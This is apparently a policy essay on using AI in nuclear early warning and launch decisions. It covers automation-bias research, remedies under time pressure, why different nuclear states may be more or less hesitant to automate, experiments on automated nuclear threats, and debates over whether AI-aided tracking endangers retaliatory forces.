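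| Calibration | Officers check it as much as its record warrants | Officers treat it as useful but incomplete evidence | The errors that remain in any system |

Horowitz associates overconfidence with false positives and the trust gap with false negatives. He draws the first link from research on business investment, where a false positive means backing a bad product. These links do not fully hold in missile warning, where an overconfident officer could make either mistake, by believing a false alarm or by trusting a system that gives no warning during an attack. A trust gap could also lead to a false alarm, if officers ignored software that had correctly identified a radar fault.

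Horowitz thinks the first stage is the most dangerous for strategic stability. During it, governments might trust AI too much in early warning, or take risks in a crisis because they overestimate what AI-enabled surveillance can detect. They might also cut the number of watch officers, leaving fewer people to notice a mistake.

Nobody has tested the model on nuclear systems. Horowitz calls it "notional" and says it is too early to make even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability. Some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a cycle of hype and disappointment. An accident can also undo progress by turning a whole organisation against a technology. Different parts of one government might be at different stages. For example, intelligence analysts might trust chatbots too much while warning officers distrust a well-tested sensor model.

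It is also hard to tell which stage a warning system has reached, because nobody can measure how well it would detect a real attack. A general who refuses to use a model to judge attacks might be showing a trust gap or assessing the model correctly. Officers could learn how much to trust the model about sunlight reflections and falling rocket bodies, where they would soon find out whether it had been right, but they could not learn this about nuclear attacks.

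### The value of a little extra distrust

Horowitz suggests that a small trust gap might help guard against automation bias in detecting missile attacks. The earlier crisis example shows how this could work. The chance of attack starts at one in a thousand, and a sensor alarm multiplies the odds by 9,900. Suppose a model interprets the first sensor's data, and officers give its verdicts only a tenth of the weight they deserve. The last row adds an invented case in which one sensor raises an alarm, the other is silent, and a separate model identifies the signal as reflected sunlight. That model is 100 times as likely to give this verdict for a reflection as for a missile.

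| Evidence in a crisis | Chance of attack at full weight | At a tenth of the weight | Ignoring the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model raises an alarm, with no other news | 91% | 50% | 0.1% |
| The model raises an alarm and an independent sensor confirms it | More than 99.99% | 99.99% | 91% |
| One alarm, the other sensor silent, and a model identifies sunlight | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

Excess distrust matters most in the first row, where it turns near-certainty into an even chance and gives officers a strong reason to wait for a second sensor. Once that sensor confirms the attack, the distrust hardly matters. If engineers had overestimated the strength of the model's evidence tenfold, the middle column would be correct.

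The last row shows the drawback of distrusting the sunlight model. Officers who slightly undervalued it would still be almost sure that there was no attack, but officers who ignored it would put the chance of one at 9 per cent. Distrust is a useful hedge only if it is slight and officers can get independent evidence in time.

### Remedies and their evidence

Training can include failures that instructors plant without telling the crew. Hawley reports that after the Patriot losses, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Experiments with automated aids support this idea, because a single failure affected how people used an aid more than a run of correct results did. But some people still follow a wrong instruction after looking at the evidence against it, because they discount that evidence or do not take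 it in.

Skitka tested other kinds of training in a second experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Students with ordinary training followed the aid's wrong instructions an average of 3.84 times out of six. Those whose instructors had explained automation bias and how to avoid it followed them 2.59 times. Telling students to verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. No form of training reduced errors of omission.

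Adding a second person did not help either, but the pairs in Skitka's study shared one screen. The officers who together caught the errors behind the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 worked at several command posts and could check other data. A second person is probably most useful with a separate source of information.

If planted failures were much more common in training than in service, officers might learn to dismiss real warnings. Instructors would also have to keep the exercises off the live system to avoid a repeat of the 1979 false alarm.

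Another remedy is to make officers record their own judgement before they see the machine's assessment. They can then compare the two, and supervisors can later check how often officers switched to a wrong assessment. The evidence that this helps is thin. Everyone in the aircraft experiments answered before receiving advice, and the young civilians still followed wrong AI advice about 18 per cent of the time. No group saw the advice first, so the experiments cannot show whether answering first helped. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's plan for a piece of writing, and found few significant differences in how often people missed the AI's errors.

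Showing users how uncertain a machine's advice is has had mixed results. West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, but in only 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. The young civilians hardly responded to the difference. It was reasonable for the cadets to give more weight to a tested adviser, but the researchers had chosen the labels without regard to whether the advice was right. A contractor that exaggerated how well it had tested a model could mislead officers who had learned to respect such labels just as easily.

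Adding explanations does not reliably improve how people use machine advice. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and criminal reoffending with AI advice, and adding a language model's written analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the advice. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced aversion to AI advice, which helps only when the advice is good.

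Commanders might hold officers personally responsible for checking machine warnings. In a study by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may just have been more careful people. Commanders may therefore gain more from choosing and keeping conscientious officers than from threatening to punish mistakes.

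### What three minutes allow

Most of these remedies are harder to use in the three minutes before a warning team's first report. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review that found people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about. Horowitz similarly warns that speed pushes decision-makers towards intuitive judgements.

Making officers judge before they see the model's verdict would use up much of the three minutes. Suppose an officer needs 90 seconds to examine the sensor data and form a view, and another 60 to compare it with a colleague's. That leaves 30 seconds to look at the model's verdict and resolve any disagreement. Hiding the verdict for the first 90 seconds would also give up half the time that instant software could save.

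Accurate estimates of uncertainty would also be hard to use. A model might give the chance of an attack as between 10 and 90 per cent, but the team must still choose between no, medium and high confidence. An officer with a few seconds left might look only at the middle of the range.

A short deadline is less of a problem for training, which officers complete beforehand, but no training in Skitka's experiment helped people notice what the machine had missed. Officers could also apply a simple rule quickly if they had practised it. For example, a command could require them to check an AI alert against direct sensor data, as Strategic Air Command did with NORAD's figures after the false alarms of 1980. This would work only if enough officers still knew how to read the data.

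## Why some states are more hesitant than others

Horowitz thinks a state's willingness to take risks with AI depends mainly on how sure it is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Every nuclear-armed state lacks data on real attacks and faces the same risk of automation bias, so these problems may explain why governments in general hesitate, but not why one would take a risk that another refuses.

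### Confidence in retaliation

Horowitz argues that, all else being equal, states that are more confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear forces, for example by automating the response to a warning. He expects evidence to settle the question in the coming years.

Horowitz and colleagues argued in 2019 that a state whose submarines would survive an attack loses less if its warning system misses it, so it can be strict about false alarms. A state that might lose its whole arsenal has more reason to want faster warning, even from software it does not fully trust.

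An invented example shows how two governments could reach different decisions about the same software. Suppose the chance of an attack in any year is one in a thousand, and the existing warning system would miss 10 per cent of attacks. A new AI system would miss only 1 per cent, but it would add a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a mistaken launch. As in the earlier rule for acting on an alarm, C is the harm from a mistaken launch and M is the harm from missing a real attack. The yearly benefit of the new system is

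0.001 × (0.10 − 0.01) × M = 0.00009 × M

and the yearly cost is 0.0001 × C.

| Government | Harm from a missed attack | Believed chance of attack per year | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure it could retaliate | A tenth of C | 1 in 1,000 | 0.09 |
| Unsure it could retaliate | Equal to C | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 |
| Unsure, and afraid that a rival will exploit this | Equal to C | 2 in 1,000 | 1.8 |

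Only the third government would gain from the new system. The last two rows differ because an insecure government may also think an attack is more likely, since a rival that could disarm it has more reason to try. If the software reduced both missed attacks and mistaken launches, all three governments would benefit, and Horowitz's claim would not help explain who adopted it.

The claim is hard to test because outsiders cannot observe a government's confidence directly. If they treated automated weapons as proof that a government was insecure, the claim could never be proved wrong. A fair test needs separate evidence, such as how many submarines the state keeps at sea or what its officials say about a rival's forces.

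### The United States, Britain and France

The United States keeps several of its 14 ballistic missile submarines at sea at any time. Horowitz suggests that confidence in the country's existing forces may be one reason senior American officials have sounded "far from enthusiastic" about AI in core nuclear tasks. The United States also decided against uncrewed nuclear bombers. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then led the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, said the new B-21 would have a crew. He liked having a "man in the loop", particularly on an aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons.

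American launch policy fits less well with the idea that confidence in retaliation reduces a state's need for fast warning. The United States keeps the option to launch its land-based missiles within half an hour, which it would have little need for if it fully trusted its submarines. Scharre and Depp's explanation, that the Pentagon has more urgent work, could also account for the slow adoption of AI without reference to submarines.

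Britain carries all its nuclear weapons on four submarines and keeps at least one at sea. France has four such submarines and also some nuclear-armed aircraft. Neither has land-based missiles that it must launch before they are destroyed, so a few extra minutes of warning would make less difference to them. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), a report for the European Leadership Network, says that both countries stress the need for human intervention in nuclear decisions. As a low-tech backup, each British prime minister also writes sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

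British and French statements fit Horowitz's claim, but too little public information exists about their warning software to say whether their practice does. Both countries' confidence also depends on very few submarines. Horowitz notes that British submarines have to pass through known chokepoints, where a rival could place sensors, though he thinks tracking them would require advances in batteries and electronics as well as AI.

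### Russia

Russia is testing Poseidon, a crewless torpedo, and Russian sources have speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. Judging by its forces alone, Russia should be confident and therefore more cautious about such systems. It has missile submarines, mobile launchers on land and about 4,300 nuclear warheads, compared with about 3,700 for the United States, according to Federation of American Scientists figures quoted in Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025).

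Horowitz's explanation is that Russia considers itself weaker than the United States in conventional forces, so it might have to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Horowitz and colleagues also report that Russian leaders saw American military advances as a growing threat, which is some separate evidence of insecurity. But his explanation makes the claim harder to test, because a state with a large, well-hidden arsenal can now count as either secure or insecure, depending on how it views its conventional forces.

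Russia may also value risky-looking weapons because they frighten others. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, describes a Russian tradition of deterrence that relies on coercive signals, deliberate ambiguity and early escalation. On this view, a crewless nuclear torpedo could be useful even to a government that did not fear losing its other weapons. She bases her argument on Russian doctrine and leaders' statements, and makes no claims about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions.

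Neither Poseidon nor an uncrewed bomber would judge whether an attack had begun. Russian specialists seem to share Western doubts about using AI for that task, judging by the defence ministry researchers whom SIPRI cites. Russia may therefore be more willing to field uncrewed weapons than to rely on machine judgement. Horowitz's claim does not predict this difference, because it attributes all risky uses of AI to a single cause.

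### China's move towards launch on warning

For decades China had a much smaller arsenal than the United States or Russia, and analysts believe it stored most of its warheads apart from their missiles. Horowitz and colleagues, drawing on Lora Saalman's research, reported in 2019 that Chinese officials feared a sudden strike that their warning systems would not detect. American officials worried more about false alarms. China was investing in AI to support military decisions partly so that its forces could recognise a disarming attack sooner. China's case is probably the best evidence for Horowitz's claim, because Saalman documented the fear separately from the investment.

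China has since improved its warning system. According to Andrew Erickson's (2025) summary of the Pentagon's December 2025 report on the Chinese armed forces, China can now detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and issue an alert in three to four minutes, about as fast as the American system in Blair's timetable. Breaking Defense reports that the Pentagon also believes China has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles "very likely intended to support" early warning counterstrike.

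China has also practised, launching several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre in December 2024, according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute. It probably also added two early-warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. These steps show that China wants to be able to launch quickly, but not whether machine learning helps its officers judge a warning.

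China's nuclear build-up could make it either more or less hesitant to use AI. China had just over 600 warheads in 2024, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. A larger arsenal is harder to destroy, which should make Chinese leaders more confident that it would survive an attack and, if Horowitz is right, more cautious about AI. But silos cannot move, so the missiles in them may survive an accurate attack only if China launches them before the incoming warheads arrive. China could therefore become more secure overall while depending more on its warning system.

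China's new satellites also have a short history, so its engineers probably have far fewer recordings from space for testing a new model. American engineers can use decades of recordings of sunlight, clouds and falling debris. China may thus have a stronger motive than the United States to use machine learning in early warning, but less data with which to do it safely.

### What Chinese writers say about reliability

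Chinese experts have written a good deal about the risks. In *China and AI-Military Integration*, a paper for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Yuan (2026) reports that these experts expect AI to shorten the time for decisions and to give inaccurate assessments when data are scarce or biased. They also worry about cyberattacks. Because AI systems are opaque, neither side in a crisis could predict how the other's systems would behave, which might make the crisis worse.

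Western experts have much the same concerns, partly because Chinese and Western experts read each other's work. Yuan's footnote for several of the warnings cites Horowitz's article alongside one by the Chinese scholar Zhang Dongdong. The warnings are therefore weaker evidence of independent Chinese thinking than they appear.

*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, examines 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 by military officers and researchers, defence engineers and academics. Several of the writers doubted that China's armed forces could develop trustworthy AI or keep their networks secure and working in a major war. They also described problems with collecting and managing military data and with building high-end sensors, and appeared worried that military standards and testing were not rigorous enough.

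Many of the same experts wanted the armed forces to use trustworthy AI and saw the technology as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), who reviewed more than 100 articles for the research organisation RAND, describe AI as increasingly central to the military modernisation that Xi Jinping has made a top priority. A Chinese officer who writes about unreliable AI is therefore probably asking for better AI rather than arguing against using it.

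The articles CSET examined also predate most of the recent progress in language models. Some of the writers work in the defence industry and might benefit from larger testing budgets. The complaints in these articles show that the Chinese armed forces have heard the technical case for caution, but a programme with Xi's support could still go ahead.

Yuan also reports that Chinese analysts expect AI to make it easier for the United States to find China's land-based and submarine launchers and attack them with conventional or nuclear weapons. They also think AI could improve American missile defences. If Horowitz is right, American progress in AI for intelligence could make China more willing to take risks with AI in its own warning system, even if the United States kept AI out of nuclear command entirely.

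### Pakistan and North Korea

Horowitz suggests that North Korea "or even Pakistan" might be more tempted by automation, because each probably considers its nuclear forces highly vulnerable. He infers this from his claim and gives no evidence that either state has acted on it.

Pakistan and North Korea both have reasons to feel vulnerable. A missile could reach Pakistan from India within minutes. According to Arms Control Today, India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war, though an Indian air marshal denied striking a suspected storage site at Kirana Hills. North Korea's 2022 law on automatic nuclear strikes suggests its government fears losing its leaders.

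But the states that Horowitz expects to be most tempted may be the least able to use AI in early warning. Neither country has infrared satellites to watch for missile launches, which would provide the main data for a machine-learning model in the American system. They could more easily automate retaliation, because a nuclear explosion at home is much easier to detect than a launch thousands of kilometres away. The Soviet Union took this approach with Perimeter.

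### Perimeter

Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, was a Soviet system for ensuring retaliation if a first strike killed the country's leaders. Horowitz and colleagues, drawing on interviews with former Soviet officers and other published accounts, write that commanders would activate it in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor for the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they detected an explosion, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff.

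If no order to stop arrived within a set time, which accounts put at anywhere from about 15 minutes to an hour, the system would give duty officers in an underground bunker the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The officers would then launch rockets that flew over the country and transmitted launch codes to the missile silos. People would still make the final decision, but they would be junior officers with no one left to consult.

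Former officials disagree about how much of this existed. Some said the Soviet Union studied or developed a dead hand but never put it into service, though they may have meant a fully automatic version. Others said Perimeter was active but did not make clear how automatic it was. Accounts differ even on the basic sequence. In Horowitz's more recent summary, the system itself launches the communication rockets. Some form of Perimeter may still be active in Russia.

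The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter, which is odd for a system meant to discourage an attack. Former officers said its purpose was to influence Soviet leaders, who would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning if they knew that retaliation was certain.

Perimeter partly supports Horowitz's claim, since a government that feared losing its ability to retaliate gave machines a larger role. But its sensors looked for explosions that had already happened, whereas early warning mainly concerns detecting missiles before they land. The system was meant to let leaders doubt a report of missiles in flight without giving up the ability to retaliate. A frightened state might therefore automate retaliation because it did not trust automated warning.

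Fear of losing its leaders in an attack does not always lead a state to automate. Both superpowers feared such an attack, but the United States relied more on delegating authority to people. From 1961 to 1990 it kept an aircraft in the air at all times with a general on board who could take command if an attack destroyed the headquarters on the ground. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also gave military commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons in some circumstances.

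### Leaders, armed forces and autocrats

Horowitz also suggests that states might be cautious because leaders usually want to avoid commitments that would take decisions about escalation out of their hands, a point he takes from the political scientist Dan Reiter. A president who automated the response to a warning could not decide at the last minute to wait. This helps to explain why governments readily promise human control over launch. It explains much less about why some states are more hesitant than others, since leaders everywhere want to keep their choices open. Perimeter, for example, reportedly stayed off until someone activated it.

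Armed forces also tend to distrust unproven systems. Horowitz writes that the difficulty of fully validating AI is a key obstacle to its use in critical American military systems. The requirements are especially demanding for nuclear forces, which must always be able to launch on a valid order and never launch without one. The political scientist Scott Sagan considers it effectively impossible to guarantee both. A new system that helps meet the first requirement often makes the second harder to meet, so officers have good reason to keep equipment whose faults they know.

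This caution has limits, as the Patriot losses showed. Horowitz also expects that political leaders who fear falling behind may push armed forces to adopt AI faster than officers would like. Saltini warns that the same fear might draw the five largest nuclear powers into a race to use AI in nuclear command. A state's caution may therefore depend on whether its testers can delay a project its leaders want. The Pentagon's testing office has done this with warning software. The Chinese experts' complaints about testing suggest that Chinese testers may have less power to do so.

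The type of government may matter too. Horowitz argues that autocrats often distrust their own officers, who might refuse an order to launch or might turn their weapons against the regime. Automation would put fewer people between the leader and the missiles. He thinks autocrats might therefore accept more risk from AI in nuclear forces, although some may at first resist delegating power to machines.

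That resistance could last, because an autocrat who replaced officers with software would have to trust the engineers who wrote it and the technicians who maintained it. A disloyal programmer might be able to disable every missile unit, while a disloyal officer may control only one. Perimeter is a poor example of autocratic centralisation in any case, because it would have passed the launch decision to a few officers in a bunker.

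The effects of regime type are hard to separate from those of insecurity because only nine states have nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France are democracies with well-hidden submarines, while North Korea is an autocracy with vulnerable forces. India is a more useful case because it is a democracy with a small submarine force. It gave the clearest defence of AI in nuclear command during the 2025 UN debate, which fits insecurity better than regime type as an explanation. But this is one diplomatic statement, and it does not show what India's forces are doing.

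### Whether automated threats are more convincing

A state could also automate nuclear launch to make its threats more believable. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) points out that Perimeter was defensive, but an aggressor might use a similar system to keep others from intervening. A nuclear-armed rival may assume that a leader's threat is a bluff, because carrying it out would probably bring retaliation, but a computer programmed to launch would do so regardless of the consequences.

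Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) with three experiments with preregistered hypotheses. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. They also read that President Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

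In one version, Putin had given the order to the Russian military in the usual way. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both versions included confirmation from British and American intelligence agencies. The first experiment also stated whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The researchers removed this wording from the other two experiments because it might have exaggerated the difference.

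Members of the public each read one version. The 117 members of Parliament (MPs) read both, in random order, because this gives more precise results with a small group. The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from answers about the ordinary one.

| Question | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is Russia to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes? | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference; about 39% for both |
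| Should Britain join in using missiles or aircraft? | Less support | Less support, but not statistically significant | About 9 points less support |
| How likely is Russia to use nuclear weapons by accident? | About 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary one. Automation did not significantly increase people's perception of Russia as a threat or their support for military spending. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected both to rise, a backlash that would have made automation less attractive to the state making the threat. However, both were already so high after the ordinary threat that they had little room to increase.

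The results for MPs only partly fit the theory that automation makes people back down by convincing them that Russia would really launch. Automation made the MPs less willing to intervene, but they did not think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates, or may have found backing down easier to justify to the public when a computer was involved. The experiment did not test either explanation.

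The finding about MPs' support is also statistically fragile. Nine percentage points among 117 people is a net shift of ten or eleven MPs. The p-value was about 0.02, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about one in 50 such experiments. Because the researchers asked MPs about three outcomes, a strict correction would lower the usual threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and the result would narrowly miss it.

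Stating the nuclear threat openly may matter at least as much as automating it. *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes a vaguer warning that does not mention nuclear weapons. After reading it, 35 per cent of the public in the first experiment thought that Russia would probably use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. After reading an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, 56 per cent did. A leader could therefore gain some credibility by making the threat explicit, without giving up control of the weapons.

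These experiments concern launch, and do not show that any government would trust AI to judge a warning. But the scenario connects the two tasks, because Russia's early-warning systems would trigger the launch without anyone checking whether they were right. If a government carried out such a plan, any false alarm could cause a nuclear strike. The government would also struggle to prove that the plan was real. In the scenario, intelligence agencies told participants that the system was on, but a real rival would have to find this out for itself. Horowitz and colleagues compare such a government to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window for the other driver to see.

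## What reticence does to strategic stability

Caution about AI in nuclear warning could make war less likely by keeping people in a position to catch a machine's mistakes, or more likely by denying them tools that would expose a false alarm. A government that thinks a rival has automated its warning may also decide to automate its own.

### Independent checks against better detection

The yearly risk of acting on a false alarm has two parts:

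risk per year = serious false alarms per year × chance that nobody catches one in time

AI could reduce false alarms in nuclear early warning but make officers more likely to believe those that remain. Suppose new software cuts false alarms to a fifth, but officers who trust it are ten times as likely to mistake one for a real attack. The overall risk of such a mistake then doubles. The software reduces this risk only if it cuts false alarms by a larger factor than it raises the chance that officers believe each one.

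Engineers could measure the first factor for common causes of error, such as sunlight and falling rocket bodies. The second is harder to estimate. In Skitka's flight simulations, when a computer aid failed to announce an event, students using it missed the event about 14 times as often as students without an aid. This result concerns missed events rather than false alarms, and trained officers should do better, but the second factor could clearly be large.

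Reticence does the most harm in the first minutes of a crisis, before a second sensor could have detected anything. In the earlier crisis example, a single alarm at that stage means a 91 per cent chance of attack. If the sunlight model then attributed the signal to a reflection, the chance would fall to 9 per cent. Without the model, or if a trust gap led officers to disregard it, leaders would face the 91 per cent estimate until radar data arrived.

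Reticence slows a crisis. When officers have to telephone one another before a warning moves up a level, each call gives someone a chance to object and gives the rival time to explain. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* names machine speed, arms racing and miscalculation as ways AI could make people more likely to start a nuclear war, even if no government ever lets a computer start one.

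| | Caution probably helps | Caution probably harms |
|---|---|---|
| The software's task | Judging whether an attack has begun | Recognising sunlight, debris or a failing sensor |
| Its error rate | Unknown, for lack of real cases | Known from thousands of real cases |
| Its place in the chain | It would replace a human check | It would add to the existing checks |
| A second, independent source | Arrives before leaders must decide | Arrives too late |

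The security of a country's forces affects both the benefits and the drawbacks of reticence. Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that nobody can judge the risks of AI in nuclear command without considering the forces it serves. For example, a state that gave up its silo-based missiles would have less to fear from a false alarm, because it would no longer face pressure to launch them before incoming warheads could destroy them.

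In some cases neither caution nor AI would help much. During the fighting of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistani air bases, one of them near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster. But a faster computer could not have identified the warhead, and an officer can check very little in 30 seconds. Pakistan would be safer if its forces did not have to respond before the missile landed.

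### AI outside the warning centre

A government could keep AI out of its warning centres entirely and still face new nuclear risks from AI used elsewhere. Lin imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites in a conventional war. If it attacked satellites that also served the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy might think a nuclear strike was coming.

Conventional war could also become so fast that leaders feared losing before they had time to think about nuclear weapons. Horowitz writes that this fear might push them to adopt launch on warning or to give commanders advance authority to launch. He also gives the counterargument that nuclear-armed states already plan for conventional defeat, so even a rapid one need not undermine deterrence. That is less reassuring if conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, as the Pentagon plans. Kimball (2026) writes in *Asserting Human Control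 to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that a cyberattack meant to blind conventional forces could then look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal.

Nuclear commands are also using AI. Kimball quotes March 2026 testimony by Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, who called AI and machine learning "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help it interpret large streams of data. The quoted passage shows that American reticence covers a fairly small part of the command's work. It does not mention attack warning, so it is not evidence that a model now judges whether missiles are coming.

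### The case that nuclear forces are losing their protection

AI might damage stability most by helping states find each other's weapons. In 2017, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known case that retaliatory forces are becoming vulnerable, and summarised it in International Security's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. They argue that states have protected their weapons by keeping them in hardened silos and bunkers, hiding them, and having many of them, and that all three protections are weakening.

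Their clearest evidence concerns hardening. In 1985, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017, better guidance had raised this to about 90 per cent. The table applies those figures to their example arsenal of 200 silos and assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently.

| Warheads aimed at each silo | Chance of destroying each silo | Average number of silos left | Chance that none is left |
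|---|---|---|---|
| One, 1985 | 9% | 182 | Almost zero |
| One, 2017 | 90% | 20 | Almost zero |
| Two, 2017 | 99% | 2 | 13% |
| Three, 2017 | 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

The improvement is enormous, but an attacker with two warheads for every silo would still face an 87 per cent chance that at least one missile survived. Some strategists think that risk is enough to deter anyone. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's defence research institute, NIDS, describes these optimists as believing that even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect. The attacker's warheads might also share a guidance fault that spared many silos at once, or the defender might launch its missiles before the warheads arrived.

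Lieber and Press compare concealment today with concealment in the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can send their data to commanders much faster. AI adds to these advances because it can help pick out missile launchers from all the data.

They conclude that further cuts to nuclear arsenals could make a first strike more tempting. If two rivals cut their arsenals but keep improving their sensors and conventional missiles, each has fewer targets to destroy and better means of destroying them.

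### Objections from physics and from practice

In a 2018 letter to *Physics and Society*, the physicist Saperstein objected that Lieber and Press had shown no significant threat to missile submarines. He thought the known laws of physics would protect the submarines, which would be enough for a devastating retaliatory strike. In the same exchange, Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology accepted the figures on silos but pointed out that only the United States and Russia kept a significant share of their weapons in them. China has since built about 300 silos, which weakens this objection.

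Carr and MacDonald's better objection was that Lieber and Press listed advances in sensors that help the side searching for weapons, without comparing them with advances that help the side hiding them. Jamming, attacks on satellites and new kinds of launcher could also improve.

Lieber and Press replied that during parts of the Cold War the United States had followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, so submarines were not inherently safe. They agreed that countermeasures work, but expected rich countries to afford them more easily than poor ones. This narrows their claim considerably. American submarines are probably secure for now, and the danger is mainly to states that have few or noisy submarines or depend on missiles carried by trucks.

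Even a truck is hard to hit, because it can move while the attacker's weapon is on its way. An invented example gives a sense of the difficulty. Suppose a truck drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a missile takes 30 minutes to reach it. The truck could then be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position. If one warhead destroys any truck within 3 kilometres, covering that circle would take at least

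(20 ÷ 3)² ≈ 44 warheads

A missile that arrived in ten minutes would reduce the number of warheads needed to about five. Roads and terrain would lower both figures by limiting where the truck could go. One warhead might be enough if the attacker could follow the truck throughout and redirect the missile in flight, but AI would have to keep track of the truck under cloud and despite decoys.

Submarines pose different problems because the underwater drones that might follow them are small, carry little power and cannot easily send messages through water, as Horowitz notes.

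In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) accepts that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today but argues that the main obstacle is money. A large constellation of radar satellites could look for the faint surface wake that a moving submarine leaves in certain conditions. Satellites with lasers could search for stationary submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Drones would then follow any submarines the satellites found, and thousands of interceptors in orbit would stop any missiles that survived the attack. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make such equipment ten times cheaper to develop and build.

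Pimpale's own figures do not establish a saving that large. At two American rocket companies, research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of spending, administration 21 to 22 per cent and production 31 to 51 per cent. If AI made research and administration free, rockets would be only two to three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale argues that this is possible because much of the production cost is office work too, and military products carry even more of it. But the attacker would still have to find submarines, trucks and silos at the same time, and the rival could see the satellites going up and would have years to respond.

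### How fear of tracking leads to launch on warning

A state may change its behaviour simply because it fears that it might one day be disarmed by a first strike. Even the United States, which has the best-protected arsenal, has this fear. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that argued for putting missiles on trucks because AI and better sensors might one day expose American submarines. They also cite Chinese research which says that China and Russia are increasingly worried about their mobile launchers being tracked. Australia, Britain and the United States were reported in 2023 to be testing AI on sonar data to help crews track Chinese submarines.

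A worried state could build more launchers, hide them better, or prepare to fire them before an attack lands. New submarines take many years and a lot of money, but a state that already has silos and warning satellites can adopt launch on warning sooner by changing its plans and training. A false alarm could then lead to a nuclear strike, where previously it would have led to an anxious wait. American progress in tracking could therefore make a Chinese or Russian false alarm more dangerous to the United States, however careful American officers were with their own warnings.

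Su and colleagues find no direct evidence that AI is a reason for any state's move towards launch on warning. China may have other reasons for its new silos and satellites, including American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons.

Tracking can also make a crisis worse without any change of posture. The Strategy Bridge's *The Intersection of Cyber and Nuclear War* explains that hunting mobile missiles makes each side's moves depend closely on the other's. If crews learn that a satellite has found them, they drive away, and the other side has to decide whether they are escaping or preparing to fire. In 1962, slow photography left hours or days between one move and the next. Near-real-time tracking would remove most of that delay. In a calm period, though, tracking could be reassuring, since analysts who can see a rival's launchers in their garrisons have less reason to fear an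 attack.

### A game between two states

A simple game shows why caution might last or break down. Two rival states each choose whether to hold back or to automate, that is, to let AI judge warnings with fewer human checks so they can respond faster. The payoffs are illustrative, and higher numbers are better for the state making the choice.

| This state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival automates |
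|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Automate | 3 | 2 |

Two rival states do best if both hold back from automating, because neither has to fear that the other will launch quickly and possibly by mistake. If only one automates, it gains speed but takes on the risk of its own errors, while the other does worst because it faces a faster rival.

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoffs are:

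hold back: 4p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 3p

automate: 3p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + p

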